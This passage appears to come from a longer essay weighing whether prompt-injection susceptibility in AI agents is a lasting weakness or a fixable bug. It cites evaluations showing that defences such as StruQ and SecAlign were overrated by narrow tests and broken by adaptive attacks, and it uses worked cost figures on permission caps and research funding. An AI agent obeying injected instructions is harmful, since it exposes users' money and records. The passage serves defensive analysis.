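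NIST's draft guide to attacks on machine learning, which Hamin (2026) describes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers how to mitigate attacks and how to manage their consequences. Public money has also supported research on a fix. The acknowledgments in *SecAlign* (2024) list the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security, along with Meta, IBM and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

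### Which mistake is easier to reverse

If people treat a lasting susceptibility as a bug, each patch can falsely reassure them. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the near-zero attack success rates first reported for StruQ and SecAlign came mainly from tests with one planted instruction, to print the word "Hacked". A company that trusted those figures might have given its agent far too much access.

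The invoice-paying company from the discussion of release decisions shows what such trust can cost. Its £100 cap costs £60,000 a year in approvals and cuts its expected losses from £250,000 to £500. Suppose a vendor announces a complete fix. Removing the cap would save the company £60,000 a year if the fix works, but cost it an extra £189,500 if the fix does nothing. The company should remove the cap only if it is at least 76% sure of the fix. That is a lot of confidence to place in an announcement, given that Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

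The opposite mistake is to treat a fixable bug as permanent. Companies would keep paying for approvals they no longer needed, developers would have an excuse for not improving their models, and funders might stop looking for a fix. To take some invented figures, suppose prompt injection costs society £500 million a year in losses and precautions, and a £20 million research programme has a 5% chance of bringing a fix three years sooner. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 3 × £500 million, or £75 million, so the programme is worth funding even though it will probably fail.

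For permissions, wrongly assuming that the weakness will last is easier to reverse than wrongly trusting a patch. If a fix arrives, the company can remove its cap in an afternoon, but nobody can take back a leaked medical record. This assumes that some of the possible harm is permanent, and that the limits haven't been written into contracts or regulations that take years to change. For an agent that only drafts text for a person to check, trusting a bad patch may do very little harm. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to the institute's request, warns that excessive caution can stall the use of agents, while unchecked use can continue until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

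Wrongly assuming that AI gullibility has a cure is usually easier to reverse than wrongly assuming that it doesn't. A funder can end a failed research programme and lose only the money and time already spent. If it never starts one, it may not discover its mistake, because no cure would appear even if one were possible. Researchers who have moved to other subjects are also hard to bring back. The history of buffer overflows, as Pant and colleagues tell it, suggests that work on defences and work on a cure can coexist, since engineers spent decades adding layers of protection while others developed languages that ruled the fault out.

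This argument assumes that a search for a cure doesn't take too much from work on containment. If the same few specialists had to choose, and agents were already moving large sums of money, a year spent on attention gates could be worth less than the containment work it displaced. The argument also assumes that funders judge a proposed cure by how it does against attackers who adapt to it. Otherwise, the research programme could itself create false assurance.
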